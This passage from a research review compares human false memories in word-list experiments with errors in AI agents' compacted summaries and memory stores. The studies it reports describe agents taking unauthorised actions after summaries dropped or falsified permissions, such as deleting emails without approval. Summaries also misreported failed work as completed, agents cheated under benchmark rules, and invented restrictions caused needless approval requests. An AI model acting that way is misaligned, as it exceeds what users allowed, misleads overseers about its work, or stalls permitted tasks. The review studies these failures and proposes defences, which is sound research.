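With one added term, the difference in the exponent is roughly *z*² − ln *n*, where *z* is the size of the effect divided by its standard error and *n* is the number of observations. Here *z* was about 2.05. If each person's response to each lure counts as an observation, *n* is 488 × 20 = 9,760, the difference is about 4.2 − 9.2 = −5.0, and the Bayes factor is about 0.08, close to the published figure. Counting the 488 people instead gives about 0.37, only weak evidence against an effect. With 9,760 observations, *z* has to exceed about 3 for the Bayes factor to favour an effect. This calculation does not explain the much lower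 0.002. But the same method also gave 0.018 for sleep's benefit to memory for studied words, which many other experiments support, so it may be too harsh on both effects. Even so, the false-memory result is fragile, because it falls just inside the 0.05 cut-off in one analysis and fails in two others.

One exploratory result bears more directly on the idea that sleep builds a gist. The more words people recalled from a list, the more likely they were to recall its lure, but this link was weaker after sleep than after a day awake (p < 0.001). The two groups tested immediately showed no such difference. Mak and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that recalling the lure depends less on the individual words after sleep. However, if sleep had made memory more thematic overall, the sleepers' intrusions might also have fit the themes better, and the researchers found no evidence that they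 did.

No single theory predicted the whole pattern. Mak and colleagues suggest that sleep strengthens the gist, or spreads activation to the lure, while also helping people reject words that were not there.

### Testing people before they sleep

Most of these experiments test people only once, after the delay, so they cannot show whether a lure was already in memory the evening before. Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep and False Memory Production*, addressed this by testing people on half of the lists straight after hearing them. Each participant took part once with a night's sleep and once with a day awake, a week apart, and heard eight lists of fifteen words each time. One group took free recall tests (18 people in the final analysis) and another took recognition tests (20 people).

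In the recognition test, sleep had no significant effect on how often people falsely recognised lures (p = 0.94), though they recognised more studied words after sleeping. In free recall, the effect on lures depended on whether people had already been tested on the list. They recalled more lures after sleep for lists without an early test, as in the usual design, but more after a day awake for lists with one. Across all lists, sleep had no significant effect on lure recall (p = 0.535), although it increased recall of studied words.

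The finding for untested lists is the one that agrees with earlier work, but its published statistics are inconsistent. Conte and colleagues give *t* = 1.77 with about 47 degrees of freedom and p = 0.016, but that *t* corresponds to a p of about 0.08. The comparison for tested lists has a larger p (0.043) even though its *t* is also larger (2.67). Either the *t* or the p for untested lists is probably a misprint, and if it is the p, the increase after sleep is not significant. The interaction between sleep and early testing was stronger (p = 0.003), so sleep probably does affect the two kinds of list differently, even if its effect on each is uncertain.

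Conte and colleagues explain the pattern by how memories change during the day. Most of the lures people recalled after the delay were ones they had already recalled in the early test. Without an early test, the researchers argue, false memories fade during a day awake, and sleep protects them as it protects true ones. An early test strengthens a lure and may also make it unstable. Being awake afterwards would then let the error persist or grow, while sleep would improve source monitoring. This account is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and their sample was smaller than the 24 per group they had aimed for.

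The experiment used fifteen-word lists, and false recall still seemed to rise after sleep when there was no early test. If that rise is real, the reversal that Newbury and Monaghan found with long lists may be specific to recognition tests rather than true of long lists in general.

### How strong the claim is

Several free recall experiments in young adults support the claim that sleep increases false memories compared with a day awake. The evidence is against an increase compared with a person's memory before going to bed. In McKeon's experiment, people tested twenty minutes after studying recalled about as many lures as the sleep group, and far more than the wake group. Conte and colleagues describe the same pattern in Payne's control groups, where false recall stayed about level over a night's sleep and fell over a day awake. On this evidence, sleep preserves false memories that would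 partly fade over a day awake.

The registered report suggests that there may be less forgetting of lures for sleep to prevent. In Mak's groups, memory for studied words faded over a day awake, but memory for lures did not. The immediate groups recalled 12.8% of the lures and the delayed groups 13.1% (Mak, 2024, *Data from "A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep"*).

Differences in learning at different times of day could also account for the small gap between sleep and wake. The sleep group studied in the evening, and the immediate evening group recalled more lures and more studied words than the immediate morning group. Compared with the immediate group that studied at the same time of day, the sleep group recalled 0.04 more lures and the wake group 0.10 more. Recall of studied words fell by 7.0 in the sleep group and 7.8 in the wake group. Only intrusions differed by much, rising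 by 1.2 after sleep and 5.4 after a day awake. The differences between the two immediate groups in lures and studied words were not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but they are at least as large as the sleep effect on lures that the experiment was designed to detect.

The sleep group recalled 13.7% of the lures and the wake group 12.6%, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Among people tested immediately, 29% recalled the lure *cold* and 5% recalled *slow*. The choice of list changes false recall far more than a night's sleep does, and the type of test appears to as well.

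The best-supported finding in these experiments is that people recall more of the words they studied after sleep. The evidence supports at most a small increase in recall of lures compared with a day awake, in young adults, in free recall and perhaps mainly with short lists. Even that increase depends on how errors are counted. Sleep has no consistent effect on these errors in recognition tests, and it may reduce them in older adults. Newbury and Monaghan warn against using word-list results to draw firm conclusions about eyewitness testimony or people's memories of their own lives.

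## What goes wrong in summaries that models write of an agent's history

Anyone who still has an agent's full history can check a summary one entry at a time, much as an experimenter checks recalled words against a DRM list. Min and Chen checked 667 summaries this way and found that most of what the compactor wrote came from the history, but many of the plans in the summaries did not.

### Which entries have no source

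The agent attempted each of 90 tasks three times. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates apps for messages, notes, payments and so on. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, acted as both agent and compactor. The compactor followed OpenClaw's instructions, which require a summary with five sections with headings.

The summaries contained 26,881 entries, so Min and Chen had a second model, Jev, check them. Jev answers a question with a probability instead of text. For each entry, a search program collected the most relevant passages of tool output. Jev then estimated the probability that the entry contained information from those passages or from the previous summary, and not only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. Min and Chen counted entries with a probability below 0.5 as unsupported.

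| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The overall share of unsupported entries means little by itself because it depends on the mix of sections. More than half of the entries are exact identifiers, which a compactor mostly copies. Open to-dos and pending user requests make up 15% of the entries but about 61% of the unsupported ones. A compactor that listed twice as many identifiers would lower the overall share without inventing fewer to-dos or requests.

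The share of unsupported entries was 29.2% in the first summary of a run, 16.6% in the second and 12.6% in later ones. Some of that fall comes from the definition, because an entry carried over from the previous summary counts as supported even if it had no source there. Each summary still had about four unsupported decisions or to-dos (4.3 in the first, 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones), so the compactor did not get much better at sticking to the record. Only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary, which means the compactor was mostly writing new ones, and removing them from one summary would not keep the next one clean.

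### Unsupported does not mean false

The 86.1% figure for pending user requests looks the worst but is the least informative. Min and Chen did not count the user's instruction as a source, because the agent can still read it after compaction and does not need a copy. Any entry that only restated the task therefore counted as unsupported. OpenClaw's software also puts the task at the top of that section. If it did this in all 667 summaries, about half of the section's 1,384 entries were just the user's request.

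The other shares are probably too high as well. Min and Chen call them upper bounds, because Jev often misses a source that exists. They tested Jev on 300 decisions and to-dos that other models had labelled. When Jev marked an entry as supported, it was right 96.9% of the time, but it found only 64.2% of the supported entries.

The annotating models also judged whether each entry was correct, meaning that an agent following it would fail none of the task's checks. They rated 92.2% of the supported entries and 90.6% of the unsupported ones correct. The lack of a source therefore barely predicted whether an entry was wrong, but the sample had only 24 incorrect entries, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

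These percentages also give a rough idea of how far Jev overcounts. The annotators could settle whether 298 entries were correct, and the percentages fit only if 245 of those were supported and 53, or 18%, were unsupported. Jev's unsupported shares for decisions and to-dos average 44% when the two are weighted equally, as they were in the sample. The comparison is not exact, because the sample drew equally on successful and failed runs, although most runs succeeded. Still, the true share of unsupported decisions and to-dos may be less than half of what the table shows.

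Models did all of this annotation in two independent rounds, which agreed on 98.7% of the source labels. Min and Chen settled the disagreements. The high agreement shows that the models applied the written rules consistently, but both rounds could have made the same mistakes.

### From a summary entry to a failed run

If about nine in ten unsupported entries are correct, any damage must come from the rest. Min and Chen looked for that damage in the 44 failed runs. They excluded nine runs of a task whose reference solution compares song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. In the other 35, annotating models traced the failed check back to the action responsible.

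In 29 of the 35 runs, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and 3 contradicted a tool output. The other 4 had support but still led the agent to a wrong action.

Min and Chen sorted the 29 runs by type of error. In three of them, the summary stated something that a tool output refuted, as with the \$531.00 for a roommate. In five, the compactor invented a deliverable. For example, when one user wanted a refund for a payment, the compactor added a to-do to verify and report the resulting transaction. The agent ended by submitting 8217 as its answer, and the run failed because the task expected no answer. Six runs fell into neither group. In these, the summary carried over an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete.

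In the largest group, fifteen runs, the compactor reworded a constraint in the user's request and slightly changed its meaning. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The compactor recorded a to-do to send Leslie the comma-separated movie list. The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including those Leslie had not asked for.

A similar error occurred in later tests of Min and Chen's filter. The user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log gives a yes or a no for each habit, so the right edit was to change the answer for meditation to *no*. The compactor instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent's next action deleted the line. Two of three runs failed this way, while the third succeeded despite having the same entry in its summary. When Min and Chen removed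 the entry, the agent went back to the user's instruction and set the habit to *no* in all three runs. The entry seems to have made the mistake more likely but not inevitable, though three runs with it and three without are too few to be sure.

The figure of 29 out of 35 has no comparison group, so it can't show on its own that bad summaries cause failures. Summaries list next steps, so agents that are doing well also follow their entries, and Min and Chen don't report how often the decisive action in a successful run followed one. The stronger evidence is that 25 of the 29 entries lacked support or contradicted the record, though the annotators knew that these runs had failed and may have judged the entries more harshly as a result. All 35 failures also came from only ten task templates, and a single template accounts for nine of the fifteen rewritten constraints. If each type of failure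 counts once per template, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry.

The set-up also triggered compaction more often than is usual in practice. Min and Chen triggered it at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld so that it would happen within each task, whereas a deployed agent may collect hundreds of thousands of tokens first. This could make compactors invent things more or less often, because a short history is easier to summarise faithfully but also leaves more of the task unfinished, which gives the compactor more to plan.

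### Deleting what has no source

Min and Chen's remedy is a filter that they call Source-Judged Compaction. The compactor writes its summary as usual. A program then splits the summary into entries, collects evidence for them and sends everything to Jev in one request. It deletes each entry whose probability *p* of having a source is below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as they were. In the notation introduced earlier, the new summary is

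*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = {entries *b* of *C*(*P*, *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *H*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>) for which *p*(*b*) ≥ 0.5}

The compactor also works from this shortened summary in the next round, so it cannot draw on a deleted entry later. The filter requires no change to the agent or the compactor, and Jev's fee is less than \$0.002 per task.

They tested it on 168 other AppWorld tasks and on 95 from OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email. They ran each task three times with GPT-5.6 Luna and three times with MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. Four of the methods only delete text.

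| Method | What the agent keeps | AppWorld, Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | The full history | 78.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| FIFO | The most recent history | 45.2 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| LLMLingua | The words that a small model finds hardest to predict | 29.2 | 26.8 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| LLMLingua-2 | The words that a trained classifier picks | 61.3 | 48.8 | 68.4 | 63.2 |
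| Fast-Jev | The tool calls and outputs that Jev picks | 61.9 | 35.1 | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| OpenClaw summary | A summary | 64.3 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| OpenClaw summary with the filter | The entries that pass | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The filter improved on the plain summary in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The largest gain is about 15 of 168 tasks and the smallest is 2 of 95. In the setting with the smallest gain, the average success rate fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.2%, so the evidence for the filter is much stronger on AppWorld than on OfficeBench.

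No method that only deletes text beat the plain summary in any setting, and only LLMLingua-2 matched it, in one setting. These methods cannot write a false sentence, although LLMLingua can probably change the meaning of a true one by dropping a word. So on these tasks, an agent did better with a summary that contained some inventions than with genuine excerpts that left out something it needed.

Min and Chen also let the compactor judge its own entries. It deleted about as many as Jev did, but in three of the four settings the agent did worse than with the unfiltered summary, so a shorter summary does not explain the filter's success. The exception was AppWorld with Luna, where the compactor's own filtering produced the best result of any compaction method (75.6%). The compactor was also less consistent than Jev. When Min and Chen sent the same requests five times, the compactor changed its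 answer on 8.6% of the entries and Jev on 2.1%.

It is less obvious why deleting these particular entries helps. Jev misses many sources, and in the sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, about two in three of the entries it would have deleted did have one. Most of them were probably correct. The filter may help because it removes the compactor's plans, good and bad, so the agent has to make a new plan from the user's instruction, as it did with the habit log. That would work only while the instruction remains visible. In a long conversation, compaction may also remove the user's earlier messages, and Min and Chen have not tested the filter there.

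The filter can also remove an entry that the agent needs. In one AppWorld task, it deleted a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. Luna worked out the restriction again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

### False approvals and false restrictions

An unsupported plan in a compactor's summary can be harmless, but an invented rule about what the agent may do is more likely to matter. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, counted only statements about permission that contradicted the record. Chu wrote artificial tasks in which a ledger lists every action the agent may take, may not take, or may take only with approval. The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

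Such statements were rare. In 2,138 summaries of new tasks, an unsupported restriction appeared in 1.2% of Qwen's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss's, and an unsupported approval in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are not comparable with Min and Chen's, because they count summaries instead of entries and leave out ordinary plans. They are also lower bounds, because two copies of a Claude model read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged as suspicious. When two people checked a sample, both found more unsupported statements than the Claude readers had.

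In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval. The summary included the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but omitted the withdrawal. In another case, the agent asked to publish release notes to the wrong place and the system refused. The compactor turned this refusal into a general requirement to get approval before publishing, which was not in the ledger.

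Chu also ran a controlled comparison, which Min and Chen's analysis of failed runs lacks. For each faulty summary, Chu restored the task to the moment of compaction and let the agent continue four times from the original summary and four times from a copy with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. The agent took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false approvals and in 7 of 120 without them. These figures combine two sets of runs, which Chu decided to pool only after seeing the results, and the whole drop came from gpt-oss and four task templates. In a further set, the number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 out of 48.

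Removing false restrictions made much less difference, so a filter that can only delete would not have helped much here. In the test Chu planned in advance, the agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restriction and in 119 without it (p = 0.58). A second test gave p = 0.027, but the result depended on a few templates. In many of these tasks the agent had already tried to publish to the wrong place, and deleting the compactor's sentence did not supply the right one. When Chu replaced the sentence with the true permission, which named the right place, the agent asked in only 43 of 148 runs.

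Many of the invented restrictions began before compaction. In 46 of the 64 cases from Chu's development tasks, the agent had already linked the action with approval in its own reasoning, often as a guess that it might need permission. The compactor then recorded the guess as a requirement. Chu traced this to a vague line in the agent's standing instructions, "Some actions need approval", and replaced it with one stating that only the rules or the user's request create such a requirement. Unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on tasks built from other templates. The agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new line is safe only where the rules name every approval the agent needs, as they did in all of Chu's tasks.

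### Errors that do have a source

A check for sources cannot catch an entry that misreports a real source. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in Claude Code. A script was supposed to send queries to an outside service and save the results to a file. The first two queries returned results on the screen, but the system then killed the script for running too long, before it had saved anything. The compactor recorded both queries as completed, with specific values, although the output file contained no successful query. A new session, running on another version of the model, treated these results as confirmed, and so did a separate chat session when the author mentioned them.

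The paper's subtitle describes this as fabricating results, which is a little strong, since the values had appeared on the screen. The compactor left out that the system had killed the script, and the word "completed" implied that the results were safe. Min and Chen's filter would probably have kept these entries because the values came from a tool output.

The author also does not explain how a script that had saved nothing could have written the eleven failed attempts in the output file, or why the file recorded only errors when the first two queries had worked. The file may come from a different run. The author had one clear case and was the only user involved. In three other incidents from the same two days, a model reported that something was in order without checking. In one of them, a database synchronisation had silently failed for twenty days. Compaction may have had nothing to do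 with these incidents.

The proposed fix is sensible even if the problem turns out to be uncommon. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, showing whether it finished normally. A killed process typically returns 143. The proposal is to keep this number next to the output of every command and, if it indicates a failure, to mark the results as unconfirmed until someone has checked the file.

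A second kind of error is joining true facts into a false statement. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) studied long-term memory, where a model writes short notes from a conversation and stores them for later tasks. In one conversation, a woman called Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy, and elsewhere in the same history she has a supportive social network. In the stored memory, she is actively building the academy with that network's support. But she had only hoped to start it, and nobody in the history had offered to help with it.

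Liu and Zhao therefore require support for every part of a memory, including the links between its parts. A memory that someone moved to Boston because of a new job needs evidence that they moved there, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. Jev's question was looser. It asked only whether an entry contained information from a source, so the memory about the academy would probably pass.

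They applied their standard to 400 memories from two collections of long conversations. The passages that the model had cited as evidence were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. They then searched the rest of the earlier conversation and found support for about 60% of these, which left 17% of the memories in the first collection and 21% in the second unsupported. The search was limited to a dozen extra passages, so it may have missed support for some memories and, as with Jev, made the model seem to invent more than it did.

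Liu and Zhao also tested whether three models could act as gatekeepers and keep unsupported memories out of storage. The gatekeepers accepted between 84% and 97% of the valid memories, but they also accepted between 59% and about 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. In a further experiment, they accepted a false combination 65% to 88% of the time when the history contained facts that made it plausible, and 10% of the time or less when the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant passages. This suggests that the models recognise the individual facts and take that as evidence for the combination.

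Stricter checking also led some models to reject valid memories. When the researchers made the gatekeepers verify four additional details for valid memories, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

### What a summary leaves out

Wrongly rejecting a true memory can do as much harm as storing a false one. In another of Liu and Zhao's experiments, a model had to answer questions that depended on a particular memory. Replacing the correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 100 points.

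Compaction can lose a user's instructions without adding anything false. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those. In the other 75, the summary dropped the instruction, and the agent deleted emails in 28.

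Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have continued in some sessions because the summaries also contained a false addition. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the compactor described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. A summary can therefore both omit an instruction and misstate the request, and repeating the instruction doesn't remove the misstatement.

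Wang and colleagues then inserted fifteen such instructions into long histories of chat, tool use and research. On average, only 17% survived compaction, and the methods that only delete text preserved almost none. On the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000. The histories were partly artificial. The researchers had stitched the chat histories together from more than a hundred separate conversations on average, so little in them indicated that an instruction from the first message still applied. But no compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occur naturally in software bug reports either.

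More capable models did better, though unevenly. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. Although the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The average number of omitted rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 by the tenth, because later summaries drew on earlier ones that had already lost some of the rules. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

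In 44 real coding sessions, the same researchers found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction, or about 75% according to a second judge. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% did. The difference is partly because many constraints in real sessions describe the product the user wants, and compactors lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

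Task scores barely reflect these losses. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the scores of the two models with windows of about a million tokens hardly changed with how often their context was compacted, probably because the agents could reread their own files. Rereading files could not recover the rules, which existed only in the conversation. A benchmark that checks only the finished program would miss a lost rule, whereas an invented deliverable can make a run fail outright, as in the refund task. Additions may therefore look more harmful than omissions partly because benchmarks detect them more easily.

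Wang and colleagues propose keeping the user's constraints in a separate list instead of summarising them. A small model reads only the user's messages, copies any lasting instructions into the list, and adds it to each summary. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions. Agents then complied with them 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%.

Another approach is to check for losses before discarding the originals. In *MEMOIR*, Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026) let a system merge stored memories only if at least two of three judging prompts found nothing missing and the merged text was at most 90% as long as the originals. The merged text also had to pass a test of how well a search could still find the original content. An independent audit of 100 merges found no losses, but the store shrank by only 1.42%. Deleting memories according to how useful they had been so far was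 much riskier, since 64% to 84% of the audited deletions destroyed evidence that a later question needed.

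## Whether the two kinds of error are the same

Researchers have given language models the same word-list test that produces false memories in people. Models rarely accept a lure while the list is still in their context, but some accept lures very often when only a compressed trace of the list remains.

### Tests with the list still in view

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, adapted five classic psychology experiments for language models, most of them tests of attention, mental flexibility or short-term memory. For the DRM test, they put twelve lists in the first message of a chat and then asked about 168 words, one at a time. They ran six open-weight models with thirty versions of the instructions, because small changes of wording can change a model's answers.

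The largest model in each of the three families accepted between 0% and 1.1% of the lures, whereas people accept about 70% of the lures from the same lists. Two of the smaller models made more human-like errors. Gemma2 9B accepted 20% of the lures and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 7%, and neither accepted any unrelated words. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of the lures but also a third of the unrelated words, so it had a general bias toward answering yes.

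de Langis and colleagues suggest that models encode information more reliably than human short-term memory does. A simpler explanation is that the models could still read the lists. A person with the printed list in hand would also reject *doctor*, and the researchers concede that comparing people and models on memory in this way is flawed.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did slightly worse on a similar test. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave it 120 words from eight lists. It recognised every studied word, even after arithmetic problems that stood in for a delay, but it also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the unrelated words. The researchers call this highly consistent with the human effect, which overstates the similarity. The direction is the same, but the rate is far below the human one. Eight lists also supply only eight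 lures, so the gap of six percentage points may come from a few answers. Two smaller open-weight models rejected every lure.

In a different experiment in the same paper, GPT-4.1 studied 980 pairs, each joining a made-up object name to a made-up location name, and then judged the studied pairs along with new pairs built from the same names. It wrongly accepted 16.9% of the new pairs when each name belonged to only one studied pair, and 52.5% when each name belonged to twenty. It still recognised nearly all the studied pairs in both cases (97.0% and 98.8%). As the test went on and the context grew, the share of new pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 12.7% at the start to 64.9% at the end.

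So a model can make memory-like errors even with the whole record in its context, if the record is long and the same parts keep recurring. In this test, the model mistook a new combination of familiar parts for one it had already seen. A long agent session produces this kind of record, with the same file names, people and amounts recurring across tool outputs.

### Tests without the exact words

Most language models keep an internal record of every token they have read and use attention to retrieve information from it. Hybrid models also have a recurrent state, a block of numbers that the model updates with each token. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so it has to compress what the model has read.

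In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read DRM lists of eight to ten words, deleted either the attention record or the recurrent state, and then asked whether an exact word, such as *sleep*, had been in the list. The table gives the percentage of words each model accepted.

| Model | Lures, nothing deleted | Lures, attention record only | Lures, recurrent state only | Unrelated words, recurrent state only | Words on the list, recurrent state only |
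|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 87 | 10 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 93 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 72 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0 | 60 | 99 | 18 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 29 | 29 | 1 | 48 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0 | 32 | 72 | 0 | 100 |

When the two smaller Qwen models had only the recurrent state, they accepted lures almost as often as words that were on the list, much as Roediger and McDermott's participants did. They rejected most unrelated words, so they had kept the list's theme. But from the recurrent state alone, they never correctly gave the value stored under a key in a short dictionary. This is close to what fuzzy-trace theory calls a gist trace without a verbatim trace.

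The models made a related error with compound words, which psychologists call a memory-conjunction error. After a list containing *sunflower* and *moonlight*, a model with only the recurrent state tended to accept *sunlight* as a word from the list. It made this error much less often when only one of the two halves had appeared.

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. A model that has lost one of its two channels was not trained in that condition, and some of its errors may come from the damage. With the attention record alone, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of the lures and 56% of the unrelated words. The largest Qwen model accepted 29% of the lures whichever channel it kept. The effect is clearest in the smaller Qwen models and in Falcon-H1-3B.

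The stores where agents keep long-term notes also contain compressed traces. Many of these stores represent each note as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and search for notes by closeness. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, encoded 24 DRM lists with a standard embedding model and set a similarity threshold that no unrelated word passed, but 58.3% of the lures did. They compare this with a human rate of about 55% and stress that they tuned nothing to get the match.

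The match is less impressive than it looks. The 58.3% rate is 14 lures out of 24, and a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 39% to 76%. The human figure matches the rate at which Roediger and McDermott's participants recalled lures unaided, whereas a similarity threshold is more like a recognition test, in which people usually accept more lures. The threshold also depends on which unrelated words the researchers tested. A second paper, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), again reports 58.3% for the same embedding model, but at a threshold of 0.864 instead of 0.82, which is possible only if no lure scored between the two. The researchers also declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs, the company whose account hosts their code.

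The figure is also easy to misread. A similarity search for *doctor* in a store that contains *nurse* and *hospital* returns *nurse* and *hospital*, and an agent that reads the results can see that *doctor* is missing. The error occurs only if some part of the system treats a close match as proof that the item is stored, for example when checking whether a new note is a duplicate.

In their second paper, Barman and colleagues tested other kinds of memory with the lists. A graph of linked notes accepted 20.8% of the lures. Keyword search accepted none, because it compares words rather than meanings, but it agreed with similarity search on only 15.5% of queries. A language model with the list in its context also accepted none.

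In an agent, then, gist errors are least likely when a capable model answers a direct question about text it can still read. They become more likely when only a compressed state or a rough match is available. Compaction falls between these cases. The compactor has the exact words in its input, but nothing prompts it to check whether a particular word appeared. Afterwards the agent has only the summary. It can reject *doctor* if the summary contains all fifteen medical words, but if the summary contains only "a list of medical terms", the agent can judge only by theme.

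No published experiment seems to have tested a model on DRM lists using only a summary it had written. In such an experiment, a model would summarize a history containing several lists, under a length limit too tight for copying every word. A new call that saw only the summary would then judge whether studied words, lures and unrelated words had appeared in the lists. The experimenter would also search the summary for lures, to separate those the first call had written from those the second call accepted because they fitted the theme.

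### The errors point by point

Without that experiment, the comparison has to rest on errors researchers have found in real summaries. The table compares a falsely recalled lure with two kinds of error from the failed runs that Min and Chen analysed: rewritten constraints, as in the movie list for Leslie, and invented to-dos, as in the refund task.

| Question | Recalled lure | Rewritten constraint | Invented to-do |
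|---|---|---|---|
| Is the false item close to the theme? | Yes, because of how the lists work | Yes: it keeps the people and things in the request and changes a condition | Usually, but it concerns what comes next |
| Does it arise at storage or at retrieval? | Unsettled, and perhaps either | When the compactor writes | When the compactor writes |
| Do true details survive alongside it? | Some | Most | Most |
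| Does it come with confidence? | Often | Yes, as a plain entry | Yes, as a plain instruction |
| Can anyone check it afterwards? | The experimenter can, the participant cannot | Yes, if the user's wording survives | Partly: the history shows whether anyone asked for it, but a plan nobody asked for may still be right |

The two machine errors differ most in how they relate to the theme. The compactor's entry about the movie list kept Leslie, the films and the text message, and dropped only the restriction to the films Leslie had asked for. Someone who remembered the gist of the request but forgot its wording might write the same thing. The change was also predictable, since a person who wants to send films from a note often wants to send all of them. Likewise, a DRM lure is the word one would most expect to find on the list. Rewritten constraints, the most lure-like error, were also the largest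 group among the failures that followed a summary entry, though most of them came from one task template.

The resemblance is limited in two ways. First, a lure is a new item, whereas a rewritten constraint often contains only things the user mentioned, in a relation the user did not state. This makes it more like accepting *sunlight* after *sunflower* and *moonlight*, or like the sports-academy memory that Liu and Zhao found. Second, and more seriously, the user's request was in the compactor's input word for word, so forgetting does not explain the error. If the error has a human counterpart, it is misreading a sentence during study, which does not involve consolidation during sleep.

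Invented to-dos look more like inference about the future than false memory. In Min and Chen's summaries, sections more concerned with future work have a larger share of entries without a source, and the share is far higher for to-dos than for exact identifiers. If the compactor were filling gaps in the past from gist, it should also have invented many facts, but it rarely did. Decisions and to-dos together were most often unsupported in the first summary of a run (54.9%, against 38.7% overall), when most of the task still lay ahead. Only 5.3% of the unsupported ones were still there three summaries later, whereas Conte's participants mostly repeated the lures they had produced in the early test.

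These figures have other possible explanations, since to-dos disappear once the agent completes them and the definition of support lowers the share in later summaries. Even so, a compactor that writes a new plan at each compaction would explain the pattern better than one that misremembers the past. An invented to-do can still imply something false about the past, because a reader who finds it listed under open tasks will assume that the user wanted it.

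In people, it is hard to establish whether an error arises at storage or at retrieval. The lures that Conte's participants produced straight after study must have formed before any sleep, while the caffeine experiment suggests that some errors arise at the test. With an agent, one can read the summary, and any false entry in it was there before the agent used it. Other errors arise when the agent uses the summary. In the coding session that Yang and colleagues describe, the compacted history contained no false statement, but the agent made up a bug when it found no task to work on. In the habit-log runs both stages mattered, because the same misleading entry did not always lead to a wrong edit.

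The sleepers in Mak's study recalled about 11% of the studied words and 14% of the lures, so they were at least as likely to recall a given lure as a given studied word. AI summaries preserve exact names and numbers much better, although they often lose instructions. A false entry in a summary is therefore likely to appear among many accurate ones, and an agent that checks a few of the others will probably find nothing wrong.

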